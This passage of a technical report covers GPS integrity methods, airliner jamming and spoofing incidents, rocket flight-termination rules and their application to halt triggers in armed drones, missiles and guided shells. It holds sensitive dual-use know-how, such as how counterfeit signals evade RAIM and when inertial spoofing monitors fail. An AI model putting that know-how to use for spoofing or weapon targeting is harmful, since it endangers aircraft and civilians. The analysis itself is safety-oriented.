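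The rate also measures how often faults begin, but an aircraft is exposed to any fault already under way. The study assumes that GPS operators flag a fault within an hour, so multiplying 10⁻⁵ per hour by one hour gives the 10⁻⁵ per approach in the fault tree. If operators took six hours, the figure would be six times higher.

A weapon designer who wanted a comparable rate for wrong target coordinates might get a count of errors from investigations of mistaken strikes, but would also need a count of all the targets that people located, including those they located correctly.

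Faults that affect a whole constellation are too rare to estimate this way. The study records two cases in GPS. In March 1993, control software failed to reconcile the time references of different groups of satellites, and ranging errors grew over two weeks to as much as 40 m. From 28 May to 2 June 2002, a wrong database value caused errors of up to 16 m for receivers using one frequency. The 2002 error alone lasted about 1/1,200 of the 17 years from 1993 to 2010. Counting it as a multiple-satellite fault would give a probability about 60,000 times higher than the 1.3 in 100 million in the tree.

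The study excludes both cases, the first because operators have acted to prevent a recurrence and the second because it would not have affected receivers that use two frequencies, as advanced RAIM does. Both reasons are sound, but the low figure then has little statistical support and depends on the argument that operators have found and fixed the causes.

The study's list of possible common causes, which includes a corrupted value of the speed of light in the control station's computer, shows how hard they are to rule out. A more serious candidate is an error in the Earth orientation parameters, the numbers that relate the satellites' orbits to the rotating Earth. This error would shift the computed positions of all the satellites together, which the receiver's own check cannot detect. The study suggests comparing positions from two constellations that obtain these parameters separately,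 and checking each new navigation message against the previous one.

### The integrity support message

Advanced RAIM receivers get their assumptions from an integrity support message. For each satellite, it gives a standard deviation, a maximum bias and a fault probability. For each constellation, it gives the probability of a fault affecting several satellites. If a constellation's record deteriorates, its fault probability can rise, and every protection level that depends on it will grow.

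The hope in the FAA study was that an aircraft could receive the message before departure or on entering new airspace. The aircraft itself would then have to detect any fault that began later. A continuous ground link fast enough to meet the six-second deadline would make the system nearly as complex as WAAS.

Deciding who should write the message took years of debate. Early plans would have let national air traffic authorities change what a constellation's operator claimed about its own satellites. *Advanced RAIM* reports that under the current plan, at least for horizontal guidance, the operator or a closely associated body determines the contents under ICAO standards, because outsiders can't easily predict how a constellation will perform. Operators would also have to publish commitments on fault rates and on how quickly they remove faults, although they are unlikely to accept liability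 for breaking those commitments.

An error in the message is dangerous because the receiver cannot detect it. If the message gives too small a standard deviation, the protection level will also be too small, and the satellite measurements may still agree perfectly. The FAA study considered inflating the figures as a precaution but warned that too much inflation would make the service unavailable too often to be useful. A weapon could receive the same kind of message before launch, but its protection level would then be reliable only if conditions stayed as the planners had described them.

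Outside monitoring checks whether the assumptions remain true. The FAA's analysts publish quarterly results for GPS and WAAS, which can lead to changes in the constants in WAAS's safety algorithms. Three years of these records were an important part of the case for approving LPV-200. GMV's *Integrity and Continuity Analysis for GPS* (2026), a quarterly check for the UK's aviation regulator, compares GPS's performance from April to June 2026 with ICAO's requirements.

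These assumptions apply only to the environment where engineers established them. The European GNSS Agency's *Report on the Performance and Level of Integrity* (2015) argues that aviation's method cannot transfer directly to road vehicles, largely because the surroundings change the causes of error and their probabilities. A missile flying low among buildings has surroundings more like a car's than those of an airliner on approach.

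### Overbounding ordinary errors

Ordinary errors come from satellite clocks and orbits, the atmosphere, reflected signals and receiver noise. Their combined distribution often looks like a bell curve near the middle, but large errors are more frequent than that curve predicts. To allow for them, the overbound is usually a wider bell curve that gives errors beyond any given distance from the centre at least as high a probability as the real distribution does.

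Suppose a ranging error has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, except that one measurement in a thousand comes from a wider bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 m. The overall standard deviation is still 0.50 m. Multiplying it by 5.33 gives a bound of 2.7 m. If the errors followed a single bell curve, they would exceed this bound once in ten million measurements, but here they exceed it about once in 13,000. To keep the rate at one in ten million, the bell curve used to set the bound needs a standard deviation of 1.1 m, which raises the bound to 5.9 m.

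The wider errors are easy to miss. A trial of 300 measurements would have a 74% chance of containing none of them.

Engineers prefer bell curves because a receiver's position error is a weighted sum of its ranging errors, and a sum of independent bell-curve variables also follows a bell curve. An Inside GNSS article proves that overbounds on the separate ranging errors carry over to the position if every distribution is centred on zero, symmetric and single-peaked. Matching the curve to the data only at the required probability is not enough, and the article cites an example in which every satellite passes that test but the position still exceeds its permitted risk.

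Real errors don't fully meet the conditions. Martini and colleagues point out that antennas and signal distortion always leave small biases, and that methods allowing for irregular distributions produce larger bounds and interrupt service more often. Engineers also have to make assumptions about the far tail. A bell curve falls off so quickly that the real distribution may rise above it at some distance, so in practice they verify the overbound only out to a chosen point beyond the required risk.

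Advanced RAIM bounds position error with a pessimistic error model, the overbound, but sets the false-alarm threshold with a realistic one, because a pessimistic model would make the threshold too high. The first phase of the FAA study assumed a standard deviation for clock and orbit errors of 0.5 m in the pessimistic model and 0.25 m in the realistic one, with biases of 0.75 m and 0.1 m respectively.

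### From a standard deviation to a protection level

WAAS uses the simplest form of the calculation. If the model gives the vertical position a standard deviation of 3.8 m, then

vertical protection level = 5.33 × 3.8 m = 20.3 m

This is close to the level that Kansas City stayed within for 99% of the last quarter of 2025. The multiplier matches the vertical half of the integrity budget, which is one in ten million. An approach with a 35 m alert limit can begin if the standard deviation is below 6.6 m. This limit is much larger than the 1.88 m allowed for fault-free errors because the protection level must also allow for rare faults.

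Reducing the risk tenfold, to one in a hundred million, raises the multiplier only to 5.73 and the protection level to 21.8 m. The protection level appears to need just 1.5 m more for this reduction, but the reduction is real only if the overbound holds that far into the tails of the error distribution. A designer could write a very small probability into a weapon's requirements with almost no increase in the protection level and have no evidence for it.

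Advanced RAIM adds a term for a fault that the receiver has not detected. For each satellite n, the FAA study uses

VPLₙ = Dₙ + Kₙσₙ + bias allowance

Dₙ is the alarm threshold for the solution separation that leaves out satellite n, σₙ is the vertical standard deviation of the position computed without that satellite, and Kₙ is the multiplier for the permitted missed-detection rate.

The shares in the fault tree supply the multipliers. One missed fault in 1,270 gives Kₙ = 3.16. Dividing the false-alarm allowance of four in a million equally among ten satellites gives a threshold of 5.07 standard deviations of the separation. Suppose the separation has a standard deviation of 1.5 m, σₙ is 3 m, and the biases could add 2.3 m:

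VPLₙ = 5.07 × 1.5 m + 3.16 × 3 m + 2.3 m = 7.6 m + 9.5 m + 2.3 m = 19.4 m

The receiver repeats this for every satellite and for the case with no fault, and takes the largest result as its protection level.

### The price in lost service

ICAO's continuity limit adds up to an 8 in 100,000 chance of losing guidance over the ten 15-second periods in an approach, or one approach in 12,500. The limits therefore allow guidance to be lost about 400 times as often as they allow it to mislead the crew. The FAA study allots half of the continuity limit to the receiver's false alarms and the other half to causes outside the receiver.

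Relaxing the continuity limit would improve integrity only slightly. In the example above, raising the permitted false-alarm rate from four in a million to one in a thousand would lower the threshold from 7.6 m to 5.8 m and the protection level from 19.4 m to 17.6 m. A weapon that could accept that many false halts would therefore reduce its protection level by less than 2 m.

Availability falls much more when the receiver is uncertain about its errors. In the FAA's last quarter of 2025, LPV-200 was available at Barrow 98.93% of the time, so it was unavailable for about 24 hours. A similar approach with a 50 m vertical limit was unavailable for about 12 hours. The position itself was good, with 95% of vertical errors below 2 m whenever the 50 m service was available.

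Solar storms can cause much longer interruptions. The 2010 FAA study projected that at the peak of the solar cycle, WAAS would lose precision approaches several times a year, for up to a whole day each time. Dual-frequency receivers can largely avoid the problem by measuring the signal delay in the upper atmosphere. *GNSS SBAS constellation specific monthly analysis summary April 2026* (2026), from the navigation magazine Coordinates, reports that the vertical protection level in GAGAN, India's equivalent system, rose above 150 m and peaked near 200 m on one day in April 2026. Aircraft could not have begun any approach with vertical guidance while the level was that high.

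The FAA study found that advanced RAIM using GPS alone would be feasible for US military approaches but not for civil ones. The military accepted a 50 m vertical limit, and good average availability over the globe instead of 99.5% at every airfield. It also based its analysis on the roughly 30 satellites in orbit, while the civil analysis was limited to the 21 that the government guaranteed.

The study treats radio interference, including deliberate interference, mainly as another cause of lost service. It recommends that aircraft keep a backup source of guidance completely independent of satellites.

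## Airliners under jamming and spoofing

Jamming drowns the weak satellite signals in noise, so the receiver loses its position or calculates a poor one. The risk budget for a landing approach counts this as lost service, but it does not allow for spoofing, in which counterfeit signals cause the receiver to calculate a false position. According to CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide for air traffic service providers, avionics generally detect jamming and often alert the crew, but no current aircraft or air traffic system detects spoofing automatically.

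On the Stanford diagram, jamming moves an aircraft into the unavailable region, while spoofing can move it into hazardously misleading information.

Most jamming and spoofing of airliners is unintended. Armed forces transmit the signals to ward off drones and missiles, and the signals also reach civil airways.

### Flights affected since 2023

Interference with airliners rose sharply in late 2023. OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing* (2024), the work of 950 pilots, controllers, manufacturers and officials, reported about 1,500 spoofed flights a day by September 2024, up from 300 a day in the first half of that year. The rise was probably less steep than that, because two months earlier OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing Risk changes, grows* (2024) had reported 200 a day in the first quarter and 900 a day in the second.

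The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, also collects data recorded aboard aircraft, which do not depend on pilots' reports. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives 39.9 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. The rate rose 43% in two years, with nearly all of the increase in the first. Airlines reported 67% more jamming and 193% more spoofing in 2025 than in 2023 (IATA, 2026), though some of that growth may reflect a greater readiness to report. The recorded data count only lost signals, so they would miss a flight whose receiver accepted false signals without interruption. IATA is still developing a measure of spoofing.

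Interference with satellite navigation disrupted nearly 123,000 flights in northern Europe in the first four months of 2025, according to a report by six countries to ICAO, summarized in GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* (2025). In April, interference affected more than 27% of the region's flights. The countries traced it to Kaliningrad and three other places in Russia.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the fourth revision of its warning bulletin in July 2026. EASA (2026) ranks the blocks of airspace with the most interference, and Ankara, Yangon, Lahore, Sofia and Bucharest headed the list for the 30 days to 25 November. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, cited reports of suspected spoofing on more than 700 flights in Gulf air corridors by March 2026.

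On 9 November 2026, GPS failed for about 20 minutes over the Netherlands, far from any front line. Dutch air traffic control considers jamming the likely cause. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) reports that around 50 aircraft were affected, while UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026) covers a wider area. Seven aircraft on their way to Schiphol reported the problem, and all landed safely by other means.

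EASA uses different evidence for jamming and spoofing in its ranking. Aircraft broadcast their positions with an integrity category from 0 to 11, which resembles a coarse protection level. A value of 11 means the position is good to within 7.5 m, and 0 means it could be off by more than 20 nautical miles. When many aircraft in one area drop from good values to below 7, EASA treats this as a sign of jamming. To find spoofing, it looks for successive positions that would require a physically impossible speed.

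### What happens in the cockpit

Many aircraft systems take their position and time from GPS, so a single false signal can cause several faults at once. Tong and Churchill reported in *Electronic Warfare Spooks Airlines, Pilots and Air-Safety Officials* (2024) that in March 2024 a "pull up!" warning sounded in a Boeing 777 at 32,000 feet over Pakistan, far above any terrain. The warning system compares the aircraft's position with a map of the ground ahead, so a false position can trigger a false warning or prevent a needed one.

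The terrain warning is more dangerous near an airport. In April 2024 an aircraft at 1,800 feet, in clear weather and with permission to land, received one and broke off its approach. The procedure for that runway called for a climb to 2,000 feet. The aircraft climbed to 6,500 feet without telling the controller, but no other aircraft was above it.

Spoofing can also change an aircraft's clock, which timestamps the text messages the crew sends to controllers over a data link. If the time is wrong, the ground system may reject the messages and end the connection. Over an ocean, the crew must then report by long-range voice radio, and controllers have to keep the aircraft farther from others.

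These effects can last long after the aircraft has left the area. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found a significant number in which receivers took more than 30 minutes to recover. OPSGROUP's experts warned, in a summary published by ICAO (2024), that a receiver may look normal after spoofing but still hold false data. According to Aviation Week's *Spoofing*, ICAO issued a bulletin on the North Atlantic in early 2025 because aircraft were reaching the ocean with systems that could not recover in flight.

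CANSO gives one year of reports from an unnamed region next to a conflict zone. The categories overlap, and the true totals are probably higher because the reporting rules are unclear.

| Reports in 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| All jamming and spoofing | 2,653 |
| Classified as spoofing | 799 |
| Crew needed a controller to steer them by radar | 513 |
| Aircraft left its cleared route or altitude | 50 |
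| Terrain warning activated | 32 |
| Collision-avoidance system affected | 24 |
| Climb without coordination | 9 |
| Two aircraft closer than the permitted minimum | 1 |

The last case followed one of the nine climbs, at about 38,000 feet. CANSO regards such climbs as the most serious effect on air traffic control. The terrain warning also takes priority over the collision warning, so a false terrain warning can suppress a real collision warning.

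A terrain warning is an automatic safety trigger, and these false alerts did harm because the trigger depended on the corrupted position. A weapon's halt trigger could fail in the same way. If a weapon diverts to a safe area when it suspects a fault, but navigates there using the suspect position, it may come down somewhere else. People also learn to ignore a system that repeatedly gives false alerts. CANSO warns that pilots may dismiss genuine terrain alerts, and an operator who keeps receiving needless confirmation requests from weapons might start confirming automatically.

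### A fault that somebody chooses

RAIM detects disagreement between satellites, so it misses errors that agree. Counterfeit signals can agree with each other, and Aviation Week cites a flight-software company's warning that sophisticated spoofing can evade basic RAIM. A better detector would not by itself rescue the risk budget, which multiplies three probabilities:

risk = P(fault occurs) × P(monitor misses it) × P(resulting error is dangerous)

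The first factor is based on past random failures. The FAA's 2010 study assumed that faults on several satellites at once would affect 1.3 in 100 million approaches. Airlines made 37.9 million flights in 2024, or about 104,000 a day, so OPSGROUP's 1,500 spoofed flights a day would be about one flight in seventy. That rate is about a million times higher than the FAA's, though the comparison is crude because many of the spoofed flights were not on approach and many of the false positions were obvious.

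Putting the observed rate of spoofing into the formula would not solve the problem, because the rate grew several times over within a year and depends on where armed forces are fighting and what they decide to do. Under aviation's rule of specific risk, a safety requirement must hold in the worst foreseeable circumstances. Near a conflict zone, this suggests simply assuming that spoofing will happen and setting the first factor to one.

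That makes the monitor's task much harder. In the FAA study's example, the receiver could miss one in 1,270 single-satellite faults because such faults were rare. If the fault is certain and any missed fault is dangerous, the monitor can miss only one in ten million to stay within the vertical half of the budget. That limit is nearly 8,000 times stricter, and the monitor would have to meet it with every satellite signal false.

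The other two factors change as well. A satellite clock fault is unrelated to the monitor's threshold or the aircraft's route, so the error may be large enough to detect or too small to matter. An opponent who knows the system can choose errors that are both harmful and hard to detect.

Random faults also tend to affect weapons independently. If each of 1,000 weapons has an independent one in ten million chance of being dangerously misled, the chance that at least one will be misled is one in ten thousand. But an opponent who finds a weakness can use it against every weapon of that type within range, so they may all fail together.

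A risk number computed for random faults therefore does not measure the risk from an opponent. A manufacturer could correctly claim an integrity risk of 10⁻⁷ from satellite failures for a weapon that any competent spoofer could mislead every time. That figure would be useless to a commander deciding whether to fire into an area where the enemy transmits false signals.

Jamming threatens integrity less than spoofing does, because the receiver can still detect that it has no usable position. It mainly reduces effectiveness, as with the jammed artillery shells in Ukraine. But an opponent could use jamming to force halts, so a commander would have to accept that the enemy will stop some weapons this way.

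### Checks that a spoofer cannot easily control

EASA says aircraft can operate safely without satellite navigation, and most of its advice is about how to do so. It advises crews to compare their position with ground beacons, listen closely to air traffic control frequencies, and watch for sudden time shifts or an abnormal difference between airspeed and ground speed. It advises authorities to keep enough beacons and landing aids working. CANSO adds that software increasingly relies on satellite signals, even in systems meant as backups. A weapon over enemy territory usually has no friendly beacon or controller, so it needs checks it can carry on board.

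Tanıl, Khanafseh and colleagues list several proposed defenses against spoofing in *Kalman Filter-based INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Aircraft*. Authentication adds a cryptographic code to the signal so the receiver can check that the data came from the satellite operator. It requires changes to both signals and receivers. It also doesn't verify that a genuine message arrived on time, and the receiver calculates its position from arrival times.

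Direction monitoring uses several antennas to measure where each signal comes from. Genuine signals arrive from satellites spread across the sky, whereas spoofed signals from a single transmitter all come from one direction. A small weapon may not have room for the antennas.

Power monitoring checks for signals stronger than a distant satellite could produce. It works best against crude interference. CANSO notes that counterfeit signals can disrupt a receiver at much lower power than ordinary interference can, because they resemble the signals it searches for.

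An inertial navigation system provides a more independent check because it calculates movement from measured acceleration and rotation, and false radio signals do not affect its sensors. But most navigation systems blend inertial and satellite measurements, using each to correct the other, and EASA lists errors in these blended positions among the symptoms of spoofing. The inertial system can therefore be used to detect a false signal only if that signal has not already corrupted it.

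### Bounding the risk against the worst spoofer

Tanıl and colleagues calculated how much protection an inertial check gives. They left out the probability of an attack and assumed that one was under way:

integrity risk = P(altitude error > alert limit, and no alarm | spoofing)

The calculation assumes that every satellite signal is false and only the inertial sensors can be trusted. At each update, the monitor predicts the satellite measurements from the aircraft's inertial motion and compares them with the ones received. It squares the differences, weights them by the expected noise and adds them up over time. An alarm sounds when the total exceeds a threshold, which the designer sets as in RAIM. The calculation then searches for the false signals that give the highest integrity risk, and its result is that risk.

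The simulation used a Boeing 747 on final approach with a vertical alert limit of 10 m. It assumed that the spoofer knew the error characteristics of the aircraft's equipment and, at first, that it could track the aircraft perfectly and without delay. The integrity risk was below 10⁻⁷ for attacks shorter than 135 seconds and 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ for an attack lasting 140 seconds. As the duration increased towards 210 seconds, the risk rose as high as 1, meaning certain failure. The monitor becomes less effective over time because the navigation filter uses satellite signals to correct its inertial errors, so false signals gradually corrupt the inertial reference.

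Tanıl and colleagues got a different result when the spoofer tracked the aircraft with a small error. If the error in the tracked altitude had a standard deviation of more than 4 mm, the risk stayed below 10⁻⁹ for every duration they examined. Gusts and the autopilot's corrections constantly move an aircraft, and its inertial sensors register movements that the false signals do not reproduce accurately. Tanıl and colleagues consider 4 mm accuracy unrealistic for any existing combination of laser, radar and cameras.

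The result shows that an integrity risk can be meaningful against an opponent, but it relies on assumptions about the attacker instead of a probability of attack. It comes from a simulation of one aircraft that treats the tracking error as random noise, independent from moment to moment. A steady tracking error might be harder to detect.

Another assumption, that the navigation filter has settled on genuine signals before the attack begins, suits an airliner better than a weapon. A weapon launched inside a spoofed area might never receive genuine signals, so it would need a trustworthy starting position from its launcher.

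The second is the quality of the sensors. The simulated accelerometers have a bias of 10 millionths of the acceleration due to gravity. A constant bias b produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds, or about 1 m after 140 seconds in this case. A cheaper sensor with 100 times the bias would produce an error of 96 m, too large for the inertial system to check a position to within 10 m.

The same formula could be used to set a halt trigger that works without detecting the spoofer. If a weapon stops using satellite signals when it enters an area where the enemy may be transmitting, its inertial error grows at a rate its designers can measure beforehand. Counting accelerometer bias alone, the error reaches 10 m after about seven and a half minutes with the better sensor and after 45 seconds with the cheaper one. A missile flying at 250 m/s would cover 11 km in those 45 seconds. Beyond that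 distance it would have to halt, accept a larger alert limit, or find its position by some means the enemy cannot imitate.

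## Rockets destroyed when tracking is lost

Launch operators already limit how long a rocket may fly without a trustworthy position. A rocket that turns off course can threaten a town within seconds, so large rockets usually carry a flight termination system, which shuts down the engines or breaks the rocket apart with explosives. This system is a working halt trigger, and one of its rules applies when nobody can tell whether the rocket has failed.

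For decades, people on the ground decided whether to destroy a rocket. Radars tracked it, computers predicted where it would fall, and an officer could send a destruct command by radio. Bull and Lanzi (2008), in *An Autonomous Flight Safety System*, put the average cost of this ground support at about $500,000 per Atlas or Delta launch attempt. They add that a person may react too slowly to a hazard near the launch site, and that military radars had sometimes blocked the command link. NASA therefore built a prototype that applies the destruct rules on board the rocket, with its own navigation sensors, computers and batteries.

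### The rules on board

Many of the rules use the instantaneous impact point, the place where the rocket would hit the ground if its thrust ended now. Safety officials write the rules for each flight into a file and load it before launch. Bull and Lanzi describe four types:

- A parameter rule compares a value, such as speed or rate of turn, with a limit. It can catch a rocket that fails to tilt onto its course after liftoff or whose next stage does not ignite.

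- A boundary rule checks whether the rocket or its impact point is inside a closed line on the map.

- A gate rule checks whether the rocket or its impact point has crossed a line. The line can move during the flight, which exposes a rocket that is not making its planned progress.

- A green-time rule limits how long the rocket may fly without valid tracking data.

One bad reading must not destroy a good rocket, so a timer counts up while any rule calls for destruction and counts down while none does. The system destroys the rocket when the timer passes a set value, 0.5 seconds in one test. With ten readings a second, a single false reading adds 0.1 seconds and the next good one removes it. If a rocket repeatedly strayed outside a boundary for 0.2 seconds and returned for 0.1, the timer would reach 0.5 seconds after 1.1 seconds. If the timer reset to zero at each return, it would never get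 past 0.2. A weapon's halt trigger would need the same protection against both erratic data and a vehicle that repeatedly crosses a limit.

Up to four computers evaluate the rules separately. Simpson's *Autonomous Flight Safety System* explains that a majority vote or a tie triggers destruction, whereas every computer must agree before the rocket may launch. The design therefore favors stopping when there is doubt, both on the ground and in the air.

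NASA tested the rules on 20 simulated launches with two rocket designs. The simulated faults included a tumbling rocket, disagreement between tracking sources, and the loss of all data at liftoff. The team then tried the system on a van and a light aircraft. They disconnected the aircraft's satellite antenna in flight, and the green-time rule called for destruction 10 seconds later, as Simpson reported in *Autonomous Flight Safety System September 27, 2005, Aircraft Test*.

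Two rocket flights followed, with the system disconnected from any explosives. On a small research rocket in 2006, one computer had normal rules and the other had three extra rules that a normal flight would break. The computer with normal rules never issued a destruct command, and the other issued one each time the rocket broke an extra rule. One of the two satellite receivers lost its signals at ignition and did not recover them during the flight, but the other kept working.

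The second flight, on SpaceX's Falcon 1 in March 2007, went less smoothly. Bull and Lanzi report that both computers called for destruction when the rocket flew erratically and broke a moving-gate rule. NASA's progress report *Autonomous Flight Safety System* adds that a position fault in one receiver led one computer to register an engine burnout and an ignition that had not happened. A setup error also started the gate's clock at second-stage ignition instead of liftoff, and the two computers issued their commands at different times. The flight is therefore weak evidence that the gate rule works, but it shows that a correct rule can fail if someone enters the wrong reference time.

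### How long a rocket may fly untracked

US regulations used to define a data loss flight time. *Data loss flight time and planned safe flight state analyses*, CustomsMobile's copy of the old text, defines it as the shortest time under thrust in which a rocket could go from normal flight to a state where its dangerous debris could reach a protected area. If tracking stops, a countdown starts from that value, and the flight ends if the countdown reaches zero before the data return.

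That definition was in Part 417 of the federal aerospace regulations, which the government removed on 10 March 2026, according to the FAA's *Legacy Regulations*. Part 450, which had been in force alongside it for five years, now applies alone. It keeps the principle but doesn't specify a number of seconds. The August 2026 version of *Safety Requirements* in the eCFR, the online text of the regulations, requires the system to abort the flight if tracking data are invalid and further flight could break a safety limit.

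The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), the guidance for Part 450, describes how to calculate the time a rocket may fly untracked. Engineers simulate many failures that begin during normal flight and discard those in which the rocket breaks up before reaching a limit. For the rest, they measure the time from the failure to the limit and keep the shortest. For example, if the simulated failures that begin 60 seconds after liftoff reach a limit after 7.8, 9.4 and 12 seconds, engineers would usually round 7.8 down and let the rocket fly untracked for 7 seconds at that stage.

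Engineers then compare the permitted time without tracking data with ordinary interruptions, such as a receiver reacquiring its satellites. The permitted time should be long enough for the data to return with 99% confidence. A permitted time of 7 seconds is acceptable if that takes 3 seconds, but if it takes 10, the engineers must refine the analysis, move the safety limits or change the mission.

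The permitted time also depends on what the rocket was doing when the data stopped. A rocket that had left its normal path but could still complete its mission may get only the time it normally takes to recover the signal, usually a second or less. One that had strayed too far to complete a useful mission should be terminated at once, unless its debris would endanger people below. The rule no longer applies once a rocket reaches orbit.

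The calculation assumes that the worst simulated failure began at the moment the data stopped, so it needs no estimate of how often tracking fails. The inertial check on spoofed airliners similarly assumed that an attack was under way. However, the countdown starts only if the system detects that the data are missing or invalid. A convincing counterfeit signal might never start it, even though NASA's prototype rejects any navigation sensor that disagrees with the main group.

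### The risk a launch may pose

Part 450 also limits the harm that a launch may be expected to cause:

| What the limit covers | Limit per launch |
|---|---|
| Expected casualties among the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected casualties among workers at neighboring sites | 2 in 10,000 |
| Chance that any one member of the public becomes a casualty | 1 in a million |
| Chance that dangerous debris hits an aircraft | 1 in a million |

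The first limit allows an average of one casualty in 10,000 launches. Aviation's limit allows two misleading positions in ten million approaches, whether or not anyone is hurt, so the two figures are not comparable.

A separate test covers the casualties expected if the rocket fails. If any foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 casualties on average, the operator must normally be able to abort the flight. If the average would exceed 0.01, the abort system must meet a stricter standard, for which the FAA accepts an assumed reliability of 99.9%.

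Suppose a new rocket has a one in 50 chance of veering off course, and that this would cause one casualty on average if nobody stopped it. The expected number of casualties is 0.02, which is 200 times the limit. If a 99.9% reliable system ends the flight and the falling debris then causes 0.001 casualties on average, the total is

0.02 × (0.999 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 1) ≈ 0.00004

which is below the limit. About half of the remaining risk comes from aborts that work, because the debris still has to land somewhere.

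A reliability of 99.9% is also much easier to test than an integrity risk of one in ten million. About 3,000 trials without a failure would support the 99.9% figure with 95% confidence, though the trials would have to resemble real flights.

The FAA proposed further changes on 5 November 2026. AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* reports that one change would let operators switch the abort capability off and on during certain phases of flight, and another would clarify when they must abort. The public could comment until 9 December, according to *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), a law firm's summary.

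### A healthy rocket and a slow destruction

Rocket Lab, an American and New Zealand launch company, first launched its Electron rocket on 25 May 2017 from the Mahia Peninsula in New Zealand. Four minutes into the flight, at an altitude of 224 km, ground equipment temporarily lost contact with the rocket. When the data-loss countdown ran out, safety officials followed procedure and terminated the flight. The Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* reports that Electron's termination system shuts down the rocket's engines.

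The rocket was on its planned path and working normally. According to the company's account of its two-month investigation, published by SpaceNews, a contractor running the device that turned the rocket's radio signals into position data for the safety officials had not switched on forward error correction. This technique adds redundant data to a transmission so that the receiver can repair errors. Without it, much of the position data arrived corrupted.

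Rocket Lab's chief executive, Peter Beck, blamed "an incorrect tick box". The company had an interest in showing that its rocket was sound, but two checks support its account. Its own receiving equipment had no similar data loss during the flight, and when engineers replayed the recorded radio signals through a correctly configured device, the data came out intact.

This was a false halt, though the officials were right to order it given the information they had. According to the FAA's guidance, lost data may mean a broken sensor, a broken radio link, a rocket that has already disintegrated, or one that is heading for a town, and nobody can tell which at the time. Aborting a healthy rocket also adds danger, since debris can hit ships or aircraft even over the open ocean. The rocket lost here was on a test flight and carried no satellite.

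Good position data existed on the ground, but the officials relied on the corrupted stream. A second, independent source would probably have prevented the halt. Onboard rules would probably have prevented it too, because they would not have needed position data sent over a radio link. If a weapon's halt rule depended on such a link, an enemy could trigger it by jamming the link.

The opposite failure came on 20 April 2023, when SpaceX launched its first full Starship from Texas. Several engines failed, the rocket lost control and began to tumble, and its automatic system fired the destruct charges. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds later, according to Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive. Nobody was reported hurt, and the company strengthened the destruct system before the next flight.

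The Electron rule was triggered by bad information, whereas Starship's was triggered correctly but the charges took too long to work. Part 450 requires operators to allow for the delay between a violation and the end of the flight. The FAA counts this delay until the abort is complete, for example when the predicted impact point stops moving. A designer who counted only the time needed to send the command would have missed nearly all of Starship's 40 seconds. Aviation's time-to-alert has the same limitation, because it ends with the warning and leaves out the pilot's response time.

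### The same rule for an armed drone

If an armed drone that flies at up to 30 m/s loses its position 300 m from the edge of its permitted area, it could reach the edge in as little as 300 ÷ 30 = 10 seconds. If stopping takes 3 seconds, during which the drone may still cover 90 m, it has to begin stopping within 7 seconds of losing its position.

Two more corrections follow from what navigation integrity measures. The last known position was itself uncertain, so the designer should subtract its protection level from the distance. The drone's speed over the ground also includes the wind:

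longest time = (distance to edge − protection level) ÷ top ground speed − time to stop

| Assumptions | Longest time without a position |
|---|---|
| 30 m/s, instant stop | 10 s |
| Stopping takes 3 s | 7 s |
| The last position may also be 40 m off | 5.7 s |
| A 10 m/s tailwind is also possible | 3.5 s |

"Stopping" has to include everything that happens until the drone can do no more harm. If it cuts its engines at a height of 120 m, it takes about 5 seconds to fall and could land almost 150 m farther on. If it tries to hover without a position fix, it drifts with the wind. A missile at 250 m/s that needs 3 seconds to stop covers 750 m, so 300 m from the edge is too late to begin stopping it, even with perfect tracking.

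A drone with inertial sensors can fly longer, until its stopping distance plus the growing bound on its inertial error reaches the edge.

### When a weapon can use the rule

The rule depends on a known top speed, which designers can establish for a weapon just as they can for a rocket. It also needs fixed boundaries. Towns on a launch map do not move during a flight, and operators can keep people out of the areas most at risk. A commander can draw a permitted area for a weapon, but the people inside it may move.

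The same arithmetic could set how long a check for civilians stays valid. Suppose a drone has just found nobody within 200 m of a target, and its warhead is dangerous out to 50 m. Somebody walking at 1.5 m/s needs 100 seconds to enter the danger zone, and a car at 15 m/s needs 10. The check would therefore expire after 10 seconds if there are roads nearby. This time limit would not protect people the drone had failed to see, such as those inside a building.

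A safe way to end the flight is the hardest condition for a weapon to meet. Part 450 requires limits designed so that aborting a flight does not put the public at more risk than continuing it. If a rocket loses tracking over a populated area, the guidance therefore calls for delaying the abort until a few seconds after a normal rocket would have passed the area. A weapon crossing a town on its way to a military base could also delay its abort, provided it stays on course without a position. Delaying would not help a weapon whose target is inside the town, because it would not fly on to empty ground.

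Rocket operators handle some of these cases by making the decision earlier. Before its path crosses a populated coast, a rocket reaches a gate where its position, direction and engine performance must be within expected ranges. If they are not, the flight ends over water. A weapon bound for a target in a town could have a similar gate over open ground, at the last point where it can still come down safely. To continue, it would need a valid position with a small enough protection level. Without one, it would come down before reaching the first houses.

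## Guided shells and missiles that already stop themselves

The US Army's M1156 Precision Guidance Kit is a fuze that screws into the nose of an ordinary 155 mm artillery shell and steers it with a GPS receiver and small fins. It also contains a halt trigger. About five seconds before impact, the fuze predicts where the shell will land. If that point is within 150 m of the target, the fuze arms and the shell explodes. Otherwise the shell hits the ground without exploding, which the Army calls failing safe.

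Troops in Afghanistan received the kit in 2013. One purpose was to let gunners fire more safely near their own infantry. The officer in charge of the program expected infantry to call for artillery more often once they had less reason to fear stray rounds.

### An alert limit without a protection level

The 150 m radius works like an alert limit. The five-second deadline counts back from impact, whereas aviation's time-to-alert runs from the start of the error. The fuze makes the decision only once, so it cannot respond to anything that goes wrong later.

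This gap is smaller than it looks. A shell heading for the target at the center of the circle would need a steady sideways acceleration of 12 m/s², more than gravity's, to land 150 m away five seconds later. Fins designed for very small corrections are unlikely to produce that. But a shell heading for a point 140 m from the target would need only 0.8 m/s² to leave the circle in the same time.

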